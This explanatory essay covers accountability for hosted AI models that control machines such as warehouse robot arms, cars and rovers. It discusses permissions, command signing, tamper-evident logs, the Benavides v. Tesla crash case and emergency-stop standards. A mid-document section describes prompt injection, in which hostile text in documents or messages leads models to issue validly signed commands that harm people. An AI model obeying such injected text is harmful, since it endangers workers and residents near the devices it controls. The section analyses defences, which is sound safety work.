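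Permission is harder to withdraw when two parties have granted it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such designs, describes one called VERA, which keeps a shared agent's access as long as one independent line of permission remains valid. This suits an office assistant that works for two departments. But if the agent controls a robot arm, the arm could keep moving after the operator withdraws its permission, because the integrator's permission is still valid. The operator's withdrawal should probably override everyone else's permission, since its workers are the ones near the arm.

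These are mostly research designs. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service in such a chain trace the permission back to the person who first gave it.

### How Tesla checks commands from other companies' software

Some cars already use simpler checks. Other companies write apps that can unlock a Tesla, open its trunk or start charging it. Tesla's *Vehicle Commands* explains that the app's own *virtual key* must be installed on the car, and that the car rejects unsigned commands.

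The owner decides which keys the car accepts. In the process that Tesla (2023) described when it published the code, the app's developer gives the owner a link to Tesla's own app, which shows the developer's domain name and asks for approval. If the owner agrees, Tesla's app adds the developer's public key to the car. According to Tesla's *Virtual Keys for Third-Party Applications*, the owner can use the car's screen to remove the key at any time, which immediately stops the developer's app from sending commands.

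A command sent over the internet has to pass two checks. Tesla's servers forward it only if the app has a valid token from the owner's account, and the car executes it only if its signature matches an enrolled key. A thief would need both the token and the private key. A command sent over Bluetooth does not go through Tesla's servers, so only the key check applies.

The car can also reject a command even when the app has every permission. For example, it won't open the charge port unless it is in park, and it won't honk the horn remotely while driving. These checks depend on the car's condition, and a remote app may not have that information.

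The documentation of Tesla's code on pkg.go.dev (2024), a site for software written in Go, describes other parts of the command record. Each message has an expiry and a named recipient, and the app and the car exchange data that prevents anyone from replaying old messages. The sample code sets the expiry at one minute, which is fine for a door lock but far too long for a robot arm.

According to the same documentation, "signer" is a misnomer. The app and the car work out a shared secret, then use it to create and check the tag on each command. Nobody without the secret can forge a command, so the method protects the car well. It is weaker as evidence in a dispute between companies, because in principle either side could have produced the tag. A record meant to settle such a dispute should carry a true signature, made with a key that only the issuer has.

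An app can also find out why a command failed. An earlier version of the documentation on pkg.go.dev lists one error for a key that the car doesn't recognise and another for a command that the car authenticated but could not execute. It also marks errors where the command may have succeeded without the app receiving confirmation. After an injury, a logged error of this kind would not prove that the car had stayed still.

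Tesla's new protocol became compulsory in January 2024, according to the company's *Announcements and Changelog*, with exceptions for fleet accounts and for Model S and X cars from before 2021. The fleet exception is awkward for assigning responsibility, because several companies are most likely to share control of a car when it belongs to a rental or delivery fleet. Since May 2025, owners have been able to see in Tesla's app how other companies' apps use commands.

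If an AI model sends commands through one of those apps, the car still checks only the app's key. The key identifies the company whose software sent the command, but not the model version or the person who asked for it.

### What AI tool connections lack

AI agents often connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. An integrator can present a robot's functions as MCP tools, and the model can then call them much as it would call a calendar or database tool.

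Model Context Protocol's current *Authorization* rules (2026) make authorization optional. Developers who use it over the web rely on OAuth, the system that lets you give an app access to your calendar. The agent's software sends an access token with every request, and the server must check that the token is meant for it. Permissions are short text labels such as "files:read". If the token lacks a permission that the request needs, the server can refuse and name the missing label, and the software can ask the user to grant it.

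The July 2026 revision did not change authorization in MCP much. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) describes six refinements that make it clearer which server issued a token and whom to trust, and notes that none is a fundamentally new concept.

These rules work reasonably well for files and calendars but leave out much of what is needed to control a robot arm. A label such as "arm:move" does not limit speed. One token can cover thousands of commands, so its expiry doesn't show whether a particular movement is late. The rules don't require each command to have its own signature and sequence number, or to identify the model version that produced it. An MCP token is also a *bearer token*, so anyone who holds it can use it. The API key has the same weakness, although an MCP token works on only one server.

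Developers can add the missing checks themselves. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes a standard way to add them for small devices. The maker lists the device's functions, each with the permission it requires and the units and ranges it accepts. A program called the bridge checks every call against the list before sending anything to the device. Yang illustrates why units matter with a model that sends the number 72 to a heater, which would make a room warm if the unit is Fahrenheit but could kill someone if it is Celsius.

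Yang tested the checks on calls that five language models had made to a smart lamp. The checks blocked all 138 attempts to reboot the lamp without permission, while plain MCP blocked none. A conventional web interface with carefully written rules did just as well, so the protection seems to come simply from stating the limits. MCP developers can also write number ranges into their tool descriptions.

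In Yang's design, the device normally accepts whatever the bridge sends without checking it, because the cheapest chips have little room for security software. Anyone who takes over the bridge can therefore control the device. An industrial arm has enough computing power to check commands itself, so its maker has less excuse for relying on someone else's computer to do it.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, argues that companies should not rely on ordinary language to define permissions. An instruction such as "run the experiment" does not specify how much of a chemical to use or which faults require evacuation. The review recommends that each permission specify the resource, the operation, the limits on values, the expiry and any approval required. It also suggests adding standard units, hazard classes and the age of the data to the Model Hardware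 Standard, which Anthropic previewed in August 2026 for connecting models to devices.

### Limits outside the model

A permission can be wrong, so a machine also needs limits that no permission can override. The arm's controller can cap its speed whatever the command contains, and a separate circuit can cut the power when someone opens a gate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that such protections keep working even if the model, the network or the software connecting them fails. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) separates the model from the software that supervises its actions, so that a site can tighten its rules without changing the model.

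DeepMind used limits of this kind when it began controlling the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 its system only recommended settings, and staff decided whether to use them. By 2018 it controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, a system in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the ones that would use the least energy within its safety constraints. The cloud system checked these settings against limits set by the data centre's operators, and the local control system then checked them against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators could return to the ordinary controls at any time.

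DeepMind and Google later tested a similar approach at two commercial sites with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. In 2022 they reported energy savings of about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other. The lower figures do not show that the later system was worse, because the buildings and the controls it replaced were different.

The second check is more useful for establishing who is responsible in a commercial building than in Google's own data centres. Google ran both the model and the plant in its data centres, so it was responsible for a bad setting whichever was at fault. In a commercial building, the company that supplies the controls doesn't need to understand the model to state what temperatures and pressures the plant can withstand. If the model proposes a setting outside those limits and the plant accepts it, the controls supplier and the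 company running the model both bear some responsibility.

Cooling is an easy case, though, because water temperatures change slowly and a list of limits covers most of the danger. A robot arm can hurt someone while staying within every limit on its list. For example, without data on where a worker is, a check may not distinguish an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second towards an empty shelf from one moving at the same speed towards the worker's hand.

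### Approving the commands themselves

People can sometimes check the actual commands. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Anthropic's Claude to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then analysed overhead images, built a route from ten-metre segments, revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

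JPL then ran the commands through the simulation it uses every day, which modelled more than 500,000 variables to predict the rover's position and any hazards. The engineers reviewed the route and made only minor changes. Ground-level photographs, which Claude hadn't seen, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided the route more finely there. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

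A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so JPL cannot steer the rover live and has to check the whole plan in advance anyway. If the rover had become stuck, JPL could hardly have blamed the model alone, because JPL's engineers had reviewed the route, changed it and chosen to send it. An approval field for those drives could accurately have named the people who approved the commands.

Nobody can review a 0.8-second action chunk before the arm carries it out. In the warehouse, the approval field can therefore only identify a policy, such as picking boxes in one area at up to 250 millimetres per second. The safety manager who signed that policy never saw the movement that broke the wrist, so a court should not treat the signature as approval of that movement.

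An integrator could ask people to approve larger steps, such as entering a new work area. This helps only if they have time to review each step and enough information to refuse it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in its details, and that someone who must approve every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

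### When a valid command is still harmful

The main weakness of command signing is that a valid signature shows only that a command came through the proper channel, not why the model chose it. Models read documents, web pages and messages from other programs, and hostile text in any of these can redirect them, an attack known as *prompt injection*. The integrator's control program would sign the resulting command as usual, and the command could have the right issuer, a tested model version and a permitted speed, and arrive on time.

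Researchers have shown that hostile text can make AI assistants operate lights, shutters and heating in people's homes. Gong and colleagues also describe experiments in which researchers manipulated robots controlled by language models into behaving harmfully.

Narrow permissions reduce the damage. In Yang's tests, the device checks blocked 125 (78 percent) of the 160 calls that models made in response to hostile text. The other 35 only changed the text on the lamp's label, which the models were allowed to do. The same blocking rate would be much less reassuring for a warehouse arm, which has more dangerous functions than a label.

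*Bounded Agents* ties a person's approval to one action, one target and one set of parameters, and each approval works only once, so hostile text cannot change the command after it has been approved. Such text can still affect what the model proposes, and a busy person may approve a bad command that looks normal.

The integrator is usually best placed to prevent this kind of injury, because it decides what text the model can read and what commands the model can give. It could keep documents from outside the warehouse away from the model that moves the arm. The company that connected the assistant to a home heating system could set a maximum temperature or ask the resident to confirm unusual changes.

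The device maker can limit the harm with a speed cap and person detection that no remote command can switch off. The provider can train its model to resist hostile text and tell customers how often the model fails to do so, but cannot inspect every site. The operator can control who adds work orders and other documents to the system. Whoever wrote the hostile text is also to blame, but may be impossible to find.

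## Keeping records that show whose part failed

A signed command helps an investigator only if somebody kept it and will hand it over. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American case about a fatal crash, the most important data had been on Tesla's servers since the day of the crash, but Tesla told the plaintiffs it had never received the data.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driving software ran on a computer in the car, so the case gives no guidance on control from a data centre, but it is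 relevant to hosted models because one company held the evidence.

### How the plaintiffs got the crash data

Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida recounted the history of the data in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). After a crash, the car's computer packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video of what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding. The plaintiffs also wanted other logs, including two minutes of radar data. They argued that the radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away, which at 62 mph is a little under four seconds before impact.

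The plaintiffs asked for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using two identification numbers, found video from the front camera and some diagnostic logs, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla.

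They were lucky that anything was left to recover. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that cars of that period normally uploaded their crash data and then marked their own copy for deletion. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcript, reports that the upload took about three minutes and that the car received an acknowledgement from Tesla's server before it deleted its copy. The experts also found the file's name, its location on the server and its checksum, a number calculated from its contents. These details let the plaintiffs demand the exact file and the server's access logs.

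After reviewing the depositions and both sides' arguments, Bloom was not persuaded that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose or tried to destroy them, though Electrek accuses the company of a deliberate cover-up. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related legal and expert costs. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes an October 2025 order that found Tesla had willfully disobeyed a court, but that order applies Florida's state court rules and concerns test reports, so it appears to belong to a different case.

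In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and it alone faced another $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that the jurors had heard suggestions that Tesla deleted crash data, so poor record-keeping may have raised the punitive award.

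Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

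### What makes a system accountable

*Practical accountability for distributed systems*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, describes a more general version of this problem, in which several organisations run a system together but each can observe only its own part. The organisations may also be competitors with good reasons not to share what they know.

The definition that suits the warehouse best comes from Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*. They imagine a judge who examines the evidence after something has gone wrong. The system is accountable if two conditions hold:

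- whenever the system fails because somebody broke a rule, the judge can identify at least one party that broke one, and
- the judge never blames a party that kept the rules.

A judge could satisfy the first condition alone by blaming all four warehouse companies every time, or the second alone by never blaming anybody. Satisfying both is harder. *Automated analysis of accountability* contrasts satisfying both with verifiability, which requires only that somebody can detect a failure, as the broken wrist already allows.

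Such a system is easy to get wrong. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) presents two repaired versions of a published protocol, Accountable Algorithms, with a computer-checked proof that each version holds both participants to account.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a working system built on similar principles. Every computer keeps a secure record of the messages it sends and receives, and other computers audit that record by running a reference copy of the software on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the auditors have evidence they can show to anybody. If a computer doesn't produce its record, the others treat it as suspect until it does. A correctly working computer can always disprove a false accusation. The guarantee of detection covers only faults whose effects reach a correctly working computer, so it would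 not cover a fault that stayed inside one company's equipment.

### Hash chains and receipts

A *tamper-evident log* lets people detect later changes to it. Most such logs use a *hash chain*. A hash function *H* turns any amount of data into a short number, typically 256 bits long, and for a good function nobody can in practice find two inputs with the same result. Each new hash covers the new record and the hash before it:

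*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*)

Suppose record 500 in the integrator's log shows the speed limit rising to 1,000 millimetres per second, and after the accident somebody edits the figure to 250. That changes *h*(500), and therefore *h*(501) and every later hash. Anyone who noted *h*(900) before the edit can recalculate the chain and see that the new *h*(900) doesn't match the one they noted.

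If nobody outside the integrator has recorded a hash from the chain, the integrator can recalculate the whole chain without anyone knowing. It could also keep two chains and show different ones to different business partners. And if a program writes a false record, the chain can't be used to detect that the record was false when it was written.

The companies therefore have to exchange hashes during normal work, before any accident. When the integrator's program receives an action chunk, it can return a signed *receipt* containing the hash of the chunk, the time on its own clock and the latest hash in its own log. The arm can return the same kind of receipt to the integrator. The signature stops the signer from denying the receipt later, and the log hash commits the signer to everything it had recorded up to then.

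Each company needs a record signed by the other, because its own log is only its own account of events. The provider's log may show when a chunk left, but the integrator can claim that it arrived a second late. A receipt signed by the integrator and giving the arrival time rules out that claim, unless the integrator says its own clock was wrong. The integrator needs the provider's signature on the chunk because the provider could otherwise deny having produced that movement. The acknowledgement in McGee's car similarly showed that the snapshot had reached Tesla.

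A company can still accept a message and then withhold the receipt, and the sender can't prove whether the other company withheld it or the network lost it. The companies could agree that if receipts are missing for ten seconds, the arm finishes its current box and doesn't start another. They don't need to sign a receipt for every chunk. If the arm gets a new chunk every 0.4 seconds, one receipt per second covers two or three.

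### What each company has to record

Each company can record only what passes through its own equipment:

| Company | Records |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Hash of each request and output, times received and sent, exact model version and settings, random starting values, every change of version |
| Integrator | Camera images and when the camera took them, instructions, chunks received, anything its software changed before passing them on, changes to settings and who made them, commands from remote helpers |
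| Device maker, through the arm | Commands received, accepted and refused, start of each movement, position, speed and force, version of the control software |
| Operator, at the site | State of gates, sensors and emergency stops, network faults, approvals, maintenance |

The parts that only carry messages are easy to overlook, but any of them can delay a movement. Besides the stages that plan and carry out movements, Gong and colleagues list *middleware*, which queues and routes messages inside the robot, and outside infrastructure such as cloud services and communication links.

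### The warehouse accident from four logs

Suppose the four companies kept these records, and the arm, as in the original accident, carried out every command however late it was. The integrator deletes its camera images after a day and keeps only their hashes. The operator has a sensor at the edge of the work area that records hands but isn't connected to the arm. These are invented entries, with times in seconds after 10:14:

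| Time | Log | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7.100 | Integrator | Camera takes an image |
| 7.110 | Integrator | Program sends the image to the model |
| 7.150 | Provider | Server receives it |
| 7.250 | Operator | Sensor detects a hand in the work area |
| 7.300 | Provider | Server sends an action chunk from the new model version |
| 7.350 | Integrator | Program receives the chunk and passes it on |
| 8.300 | Arm | Controller receives the chunk and starts moving |
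| 8.500 | Arm | Force sensor registers a blow |

The arm acted on an image that was 1.2 seconds old, but the image was valid for only 0.8 seconds. Nearly all the delay occurred on the warehouse's network, between the integrator's program and the arm. If the arm had checked the age of its commands, it would have rejected this chunk.

The speed limit mattered too. At 1,000 millimetres per second, ignoring the time it needs to accelerate, the arm covered 200 millimetres before it hit the worker. At the old limit of 250 millimetres per second, it would have taken 0.8 seconds to cover that distance, giving the worker another 0.6 seconds to pull back.

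The model update probably made no difference, because the hand arrived 0.15 seconds after the camera took the image and no version of the model could have detected it. The provider may have been careless to release an untested version, but on this evidence that did not cause the broken wrist, unless the old version would have avoided that spot anyway. The 50 percent share assumed earlier for the provider would be hard to defend, and the device maker and the integrator would have to bear more.

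### One missing log or one bad clock

Suppose the integrator's log is gone. The provider's log shows the chunk leaving at 7.300, and the arm's log shows it arriving at 8.300. The delay may have occurred on the way from the data centre to the integrator's program, or after the chunk reached the program. The integrator will prefer the first explanation and the provider the second. If the provider still has the receipt that the integrator signed at 7.350, it can show that the chunk reached the program promptly and the delay came afterwards.

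A wrong clock can make it as hard to tell whose part failed as a missing log can. If the operator's clock was a quarter of a second fast, the hand actually entered the work area at 7.000, before the camera took the image. The model then had a chance to detect the hand and sent the arm there anyway. If nobody knows whether the clock was right, the records can't show whether the model made a serious mistake or none at all.

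The lateness of the command is more robust. Even if the arm's clock was also a quarter of a second fast, the image was 0.95 seconds old when the arm moved, which is still too old. In general, if two clocks may be wrong by up to *ε*<sub>1</sub> and *ε*<sub>2</sub>, an investigator can put two events in order only when

|*t*<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sub>2</sub>| > *ε*<sub>1</sub> + *ε*<sub>2</sub>

The hand and the image are 0.15 seconds apart, so an error of 0.25 seconds in one clock is enough to make their order uncertain.

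Companies that exchange messages can compare their clocks without special equipment. The integrator sent its request at 7.110 and got the answer at 7.350, a wait of 240 milliseconds by its own clock. The provider's clock shows the server had the request for 150 of those milliseconds, so the two journeys took 90 milliseconds together. If each took half, the provider's clock was 5 milliseconds behind the integrator's. If the split was uneven, that estimate is off by at most 45 milliseconds. Computers on the internet routinely set their clocks this way.

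The calculation needs messages in both directions, but the operator's sensor only sends them. Wiring the sensor to the arm's controller would help, because the controller could then record when the sensor detected a hand and when the arm moved, using the same clock. Keeping the image would help even more, because anyone could check it to see whether a hand was there.

### Running the model again

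With the image, the provider could also run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the movements they produce. The auditors in *PeerReview* work this way, but they depend on software that always gives the same output for the same input, and hosted models often don't.

Many robot models, including π0, produce an action chunk by refining random noise, so different starting noise produces a somewhat different movement. The provider can remove this variation by saving the random starting values. The model may also have used earlier images from the same connection, and somebody has to save those too.

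Rounding is harder to control. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The same image can therefore lead to different outputs depending on how busy the server is.

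Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured how batch size affects a model's answers in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a language model the same question 1,000 times, with settings that should have removed all randomness, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. A provider could offer this repeatable version to customers who operate robots, or at least use it for investigations.

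Investigators may be able to show that a defect was a *likely* cause without reproducing the exact movement. They could run each version 1,000 times on the stored image and count how often the arm passes through the place where the hand was. Suppose the new version does so 600 times and the old one 150 times. The excess is 450 of the 600, so there is at least a 75 percent chance that the old version would not have made the movement that caused the injury. This test is possible only if the provider still has both versions in working order.

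### Checking which model ran

Replay also assumes the provider is running the version it used at the time. A signed version name may still be false, but there are several ways to check it.

An integrator can check whether a provider has changed a model by comparing the service's outputs with those of a known copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different outputs from the models Meta had released. An integrator could run such a test each morning against outputs it saved when it approved the model, which would catch an unannounced change of version within a day. Because the test needs many samples, it could not show with certainty whether the one chunk that broke the wrist came from a changed model.

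Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, which is called *remote attestation*. If the statement includes a hash of the model and the software ties each output to it, the integrator gets evidence of which model produced each chunk, with little delay. The integrator still has to trust the processor's maker and whoever has physical access to the server. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses inexpensive equipment on a server's memory to extract the keys that sign these statements. This is a problem for accident investigations because the provider or its cloud company has physical access to the server and is also the party under suspicion.

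A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need for that trust by letting a provider prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, without revealing the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced such proofs for language models with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. That is far too slow for every action chunk but acceptable for one disputed chunk months later. The proof is possible only if the provider published a hash-like commitment to the model beforehand and still has the inputs.

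Even a flawless proof shows only which model ran on which input. The input may still have been the wrong image, and the approved model may have been dangerous.

### Deleting data and watching workers

The Benavides family filed suit two years after the crash and asked for the data two years after that. Few model providers keep customers' data that long. OpenAI, for instance, has normally deleted API inputs and outputs after 30 days, and some business customers can arrange for it to store none. Customers want their data deleted quickly or not stored because it may contain trade secrets or pictures of their staff.

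The two aims conflicted in 2025, when a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by newspapers. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users who were not involved in the dispute. Its duty to keep saving new data ended that September.

In a warehouse, the camera images are the hardest records to keep, because they take up the most space and mostly show people at work. One image every 0.4 seconds comes to 72,000 in an eight-hour shift, or 7.2 gigabytes if each takes 100 kilobytes. The hashes, times, version names and receipts might take 500 bytes per chunk, or 36 megabytes a shift. At 250 shifts a year, three years of those smaller records come to 27 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

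So the companies could keep the small records until injury claims expire and delete the images after a few weeks, unless there is an incident. A blow to the arm, an emergency stop or a report of an injury would require all four companies to preserve everything from the minutes around it. This rule would have served the integrator in the reconstruction much better than deleting its images after a day. But it can miss an injury that nobody reports in time, such as a sore wrist that turns out a month later to be a fracture.

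Deleting an image does not break the hash chain, because the chain contains only the image's hash. But if a record includes a worker's name, nobody can erase the name without breaking the chain. Hashing the name or badge number is not enough, because a computer can hash 100,000 possible badge numbers in well under a second and find the match. The program should add a secret random value to each badge number before hashing it, and delete that value when the worker's identity has to be erased.

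Gong and colleagues list excessive collection, retention and misuse of data as privacy risks of robots, since a robot's records can reveal who people are and how they behave. European data protection law lets a company keep personal data that it needs for legal claims, but the company can't keep everything forever in case there is an accident. In December 2023 France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business, partly because it kept detailed data from every worker's scanner for 31 days. An accident log that managers can also use to count a worker's pauses would be open to the same objection.

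Four companies keep logs, and each has a reason to blame the worker for reaching in, while the worker keeps no logs at all. A works council or union could hold a copy of the daily hashes. The hashes would not reveal anyone's movements, but the companies could no longer agree to alter a day's logs without the change being detectable.

### Recorders that already exist

Most new cars have an *event data recorder*, which stores data such as speed, braking and steering around a crash. American rules long required five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024 the road safety regulator adopted a rule extending this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. The maker must also ensure that outsiders can buy a tool to read the recorder. A 2015 federal law makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee. The owner therefore doesn't have to rely on the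 maker to find the file, whereas the plaintiffs had to rely on Tesla to find its snapshot. But a standard recorder stores data on how the car moved and very little on why its software moved it that way.

For cars with automated lane keeping, a United Nations regulation requires an additional recorder that logs when the system was driving, when it prompted the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. The log is good evidence of whether the driver or the system was in control. But its times only have to be accurate to within a second, and in the warehouse a discrepancy of a quarter of a second was enough to confuse the investigation.

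In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder for robots, modelled on aircraft flight recorders, that would continuously store sensor data and the relevant parts of the robot's internal decisions. Winfield and colleagues published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots in 2022. A recorder like this would have captured the late chunk and the speed of the arm. Because it sits in the robot, however, it can record the model version the provider named but can't confirm that the provider ran that version.

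General standards for AI records are less developed. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets levels of transparency for several groups, including accident investigators. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging by AI systems. A general logging standard can give companies a common vocabulary for events, which would save investigators a lot of work. Settling a case like the warehouse accident would also require companies to agree on how closely their clocks must match and who must send a receipt to whom.

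### When every part followed its specification

Under the definition of accountability, the judge can identify a party that broke a rule only if someone has already written that rule. In the warehouse, the arm's specification may not have mentioned command expiry, its settings may have allowed a speed of 1,000 millimetres per second, and the provider's terms may have allowed updates without notice. An investigator with perfect logs could then find that every component did what its specification required. A court would still have to decide whether an arm built to that specification is reasonably safe.

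The appeal in *Benavides* is largely about such a question. According to Electrek, the recovered data showed at trial that the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, and that Autopilot stayed on without telling McGee to take over. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented the use of Autopilot on such roads, monitored the driver with a camera and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane.

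The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator. Florida law judges a design by what was known when the manufacturer built the product. The brief also warns that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake needlessly and be hit from behind.

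That is a fair objection to the extra braking, which could prevent one accident but cause another. It is a weaker objection to restricting Autopilot by location, since the car already had the map data needed to do so. The recovered data help a court see that difference, but they can't show how much safety a driver in 2019 was entitled to expect.

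## Stopping the machine, and who answers for the stop

In the reconstruction of the warehouse accident, the operator's sensor detected the worker's hand about a second before the arm began to move, but nobody had connected the sensor to the arm. A connected sensor could have kept the arm still, regardless of the command it received or its speed limit.

Four switches can stop a machine that a hosted model controls, and they are in different hands:

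| Switch | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Anyone standing at the machine | Stops the motors when a person presses a button |
| Automatic stop | Nobody in the moment; the device maker and integrator design it | Stops the machine when commands cease or expire, or when a sensor detects a person |
| Remote stop | The integrator's or operator's staff | Sends a stop command over a network |
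| Suspension of service | The model provider | Ends the supply of new commands |

A suspension alone doesn't stop the arm, which finishes the last chunk of commands it received and then does whatever the device maker and integrator have programmed. The AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system, but it doesn't settle which of these switches they should have.

### Stop categories and the emergency stop

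IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. According to Schneider Electric, a machine in a category 0 stop cuts the power to its motors immediately. In a category 1 stop, the machine keeps the power on to slow down in a controlled way, then cuts the power once it is still. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards.

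Category 0 is the most robust because it doesn't depend on a working controller. On most robot arms, brakes then clamp the joints wherever they are. Category 1 is gentler and more predictable. Category 2 suits a short pause because the arm can resume immediately. But an arm with live motors can also restart unexpectedly, so something has to check that it stays still.

ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, allows stop categories 0 and 1 but not 2. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, as an earlier edition also required (ISO, 1996). Releasing the button must not restart the machine.

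Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure", a backup rather than a primary means of reducing risk. It is a backup because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button. In the warehouse, the arm hit the worker 0.2 seconds after it started moving, too soon for anyone to have pressed the button.

### Why the protective stop has to be local

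An automatic stop can be fast enough if the sensor is far enough from the danger. ISO 13855 says how far. Engineers long used the formula *S* = *K* × *T* + *C*, and many guides still print it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the version in force since November 2024, which replaces *C* with two terms:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

*S* is the distance between the sensor's detection zone and the danger. *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, normally 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching hand. *T* is the time from when the sensor trips until the danger is over, including the time the electronics take to respond, the braking time and a tolerance. *D*<sub>DS</sub> allows for how far a hand can get past the sensor before tripping it, and *Z* for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

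If the arm stops within 0.3 seconds, a walking person covers 0.48 metres in that time. If it takes 2 seconds, they cover 3.2 metres. The two added terms come on top. If the dangerous part can itself move towards the person, the standard also adds its travel, *S*<sub>M</sub>. For a machine that doesn't speed up before it brakes, that is

*S*<sub>M</sub> = *v*<sub>0</sub> × *T* − ½ × *d* × *t*<sub>m</sub>²

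where *v*<sub>0</sub> is its starting speed, *d* its deceleration and *t*<sub>m</sub> the braking time. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second and spends the last 0.2 seconds of *T* braking at 5 metres per second squared:

| | *T* = 0.3 s | *T* = 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks | 0.48 m | 3.20 m |
| The arm moves towards them | 0.20 m | 1.90 m |
| Total, before *D*<sub>DS</sub> and *Z* | 0.68 m | 5.10 m |

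A warehouse can usually spare 70 centimetres around an arm. It can hardly spare five metres.

A remote helper's stop command belongs in or near the slow column. If the video arrives 0.2 seconds late, the helper takes 1 second to react, the command takes 0.1 seconds and the arm brakes for 0.2 seconds, *T* is 1.5 seconds, and a walking person covers 2.4 metres in that time. The remote stop is useful for a jammed box or an arm that is behaving oddly, but it is too slow to keep a hand out of the gripper.

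The distance formula has to use the worst network delay, not the usual one. With a fast connection to a hosted model, Modal's figure of 10 to 15 milliseconds of added network delay would add only 24 millimetres at walking speed, but in the warehouse a chunk took almost a second to cross the building. Pilz notes that anyone who measures *T* on a machine has to take the highest of ten measurements, but ten measurements of a network won't show its worst delay. When the connection fails altogether, *T* has no upper limit and no distance is large enough. The sensor, the safety controller and the brakes therefore have to be on site and able to work without the network.

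Google DeepMind doesn't call its models' ability to stop near people safety-rated. It compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. A model that detects people can add useful protection, for example by slowing the machine before anyone reaches the light curtain, as long as nobody relies on the model when calculating a safety distance.

### When the commands stop arriving

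Losing contact with the model creates a separate danger. Suppose an arm moving at 1 metre per second has just received a one-second action chunk when the connection drops. One second is an assumption, and many real chunks are shorter. If the arm finishes the chunk, it travels another metre with nobody in control, plus about 10 centimetres if it still has to brake at the end. At the integrator's old limit of 250 millimetres per second, it would travel 25 centimetres during the chunk.

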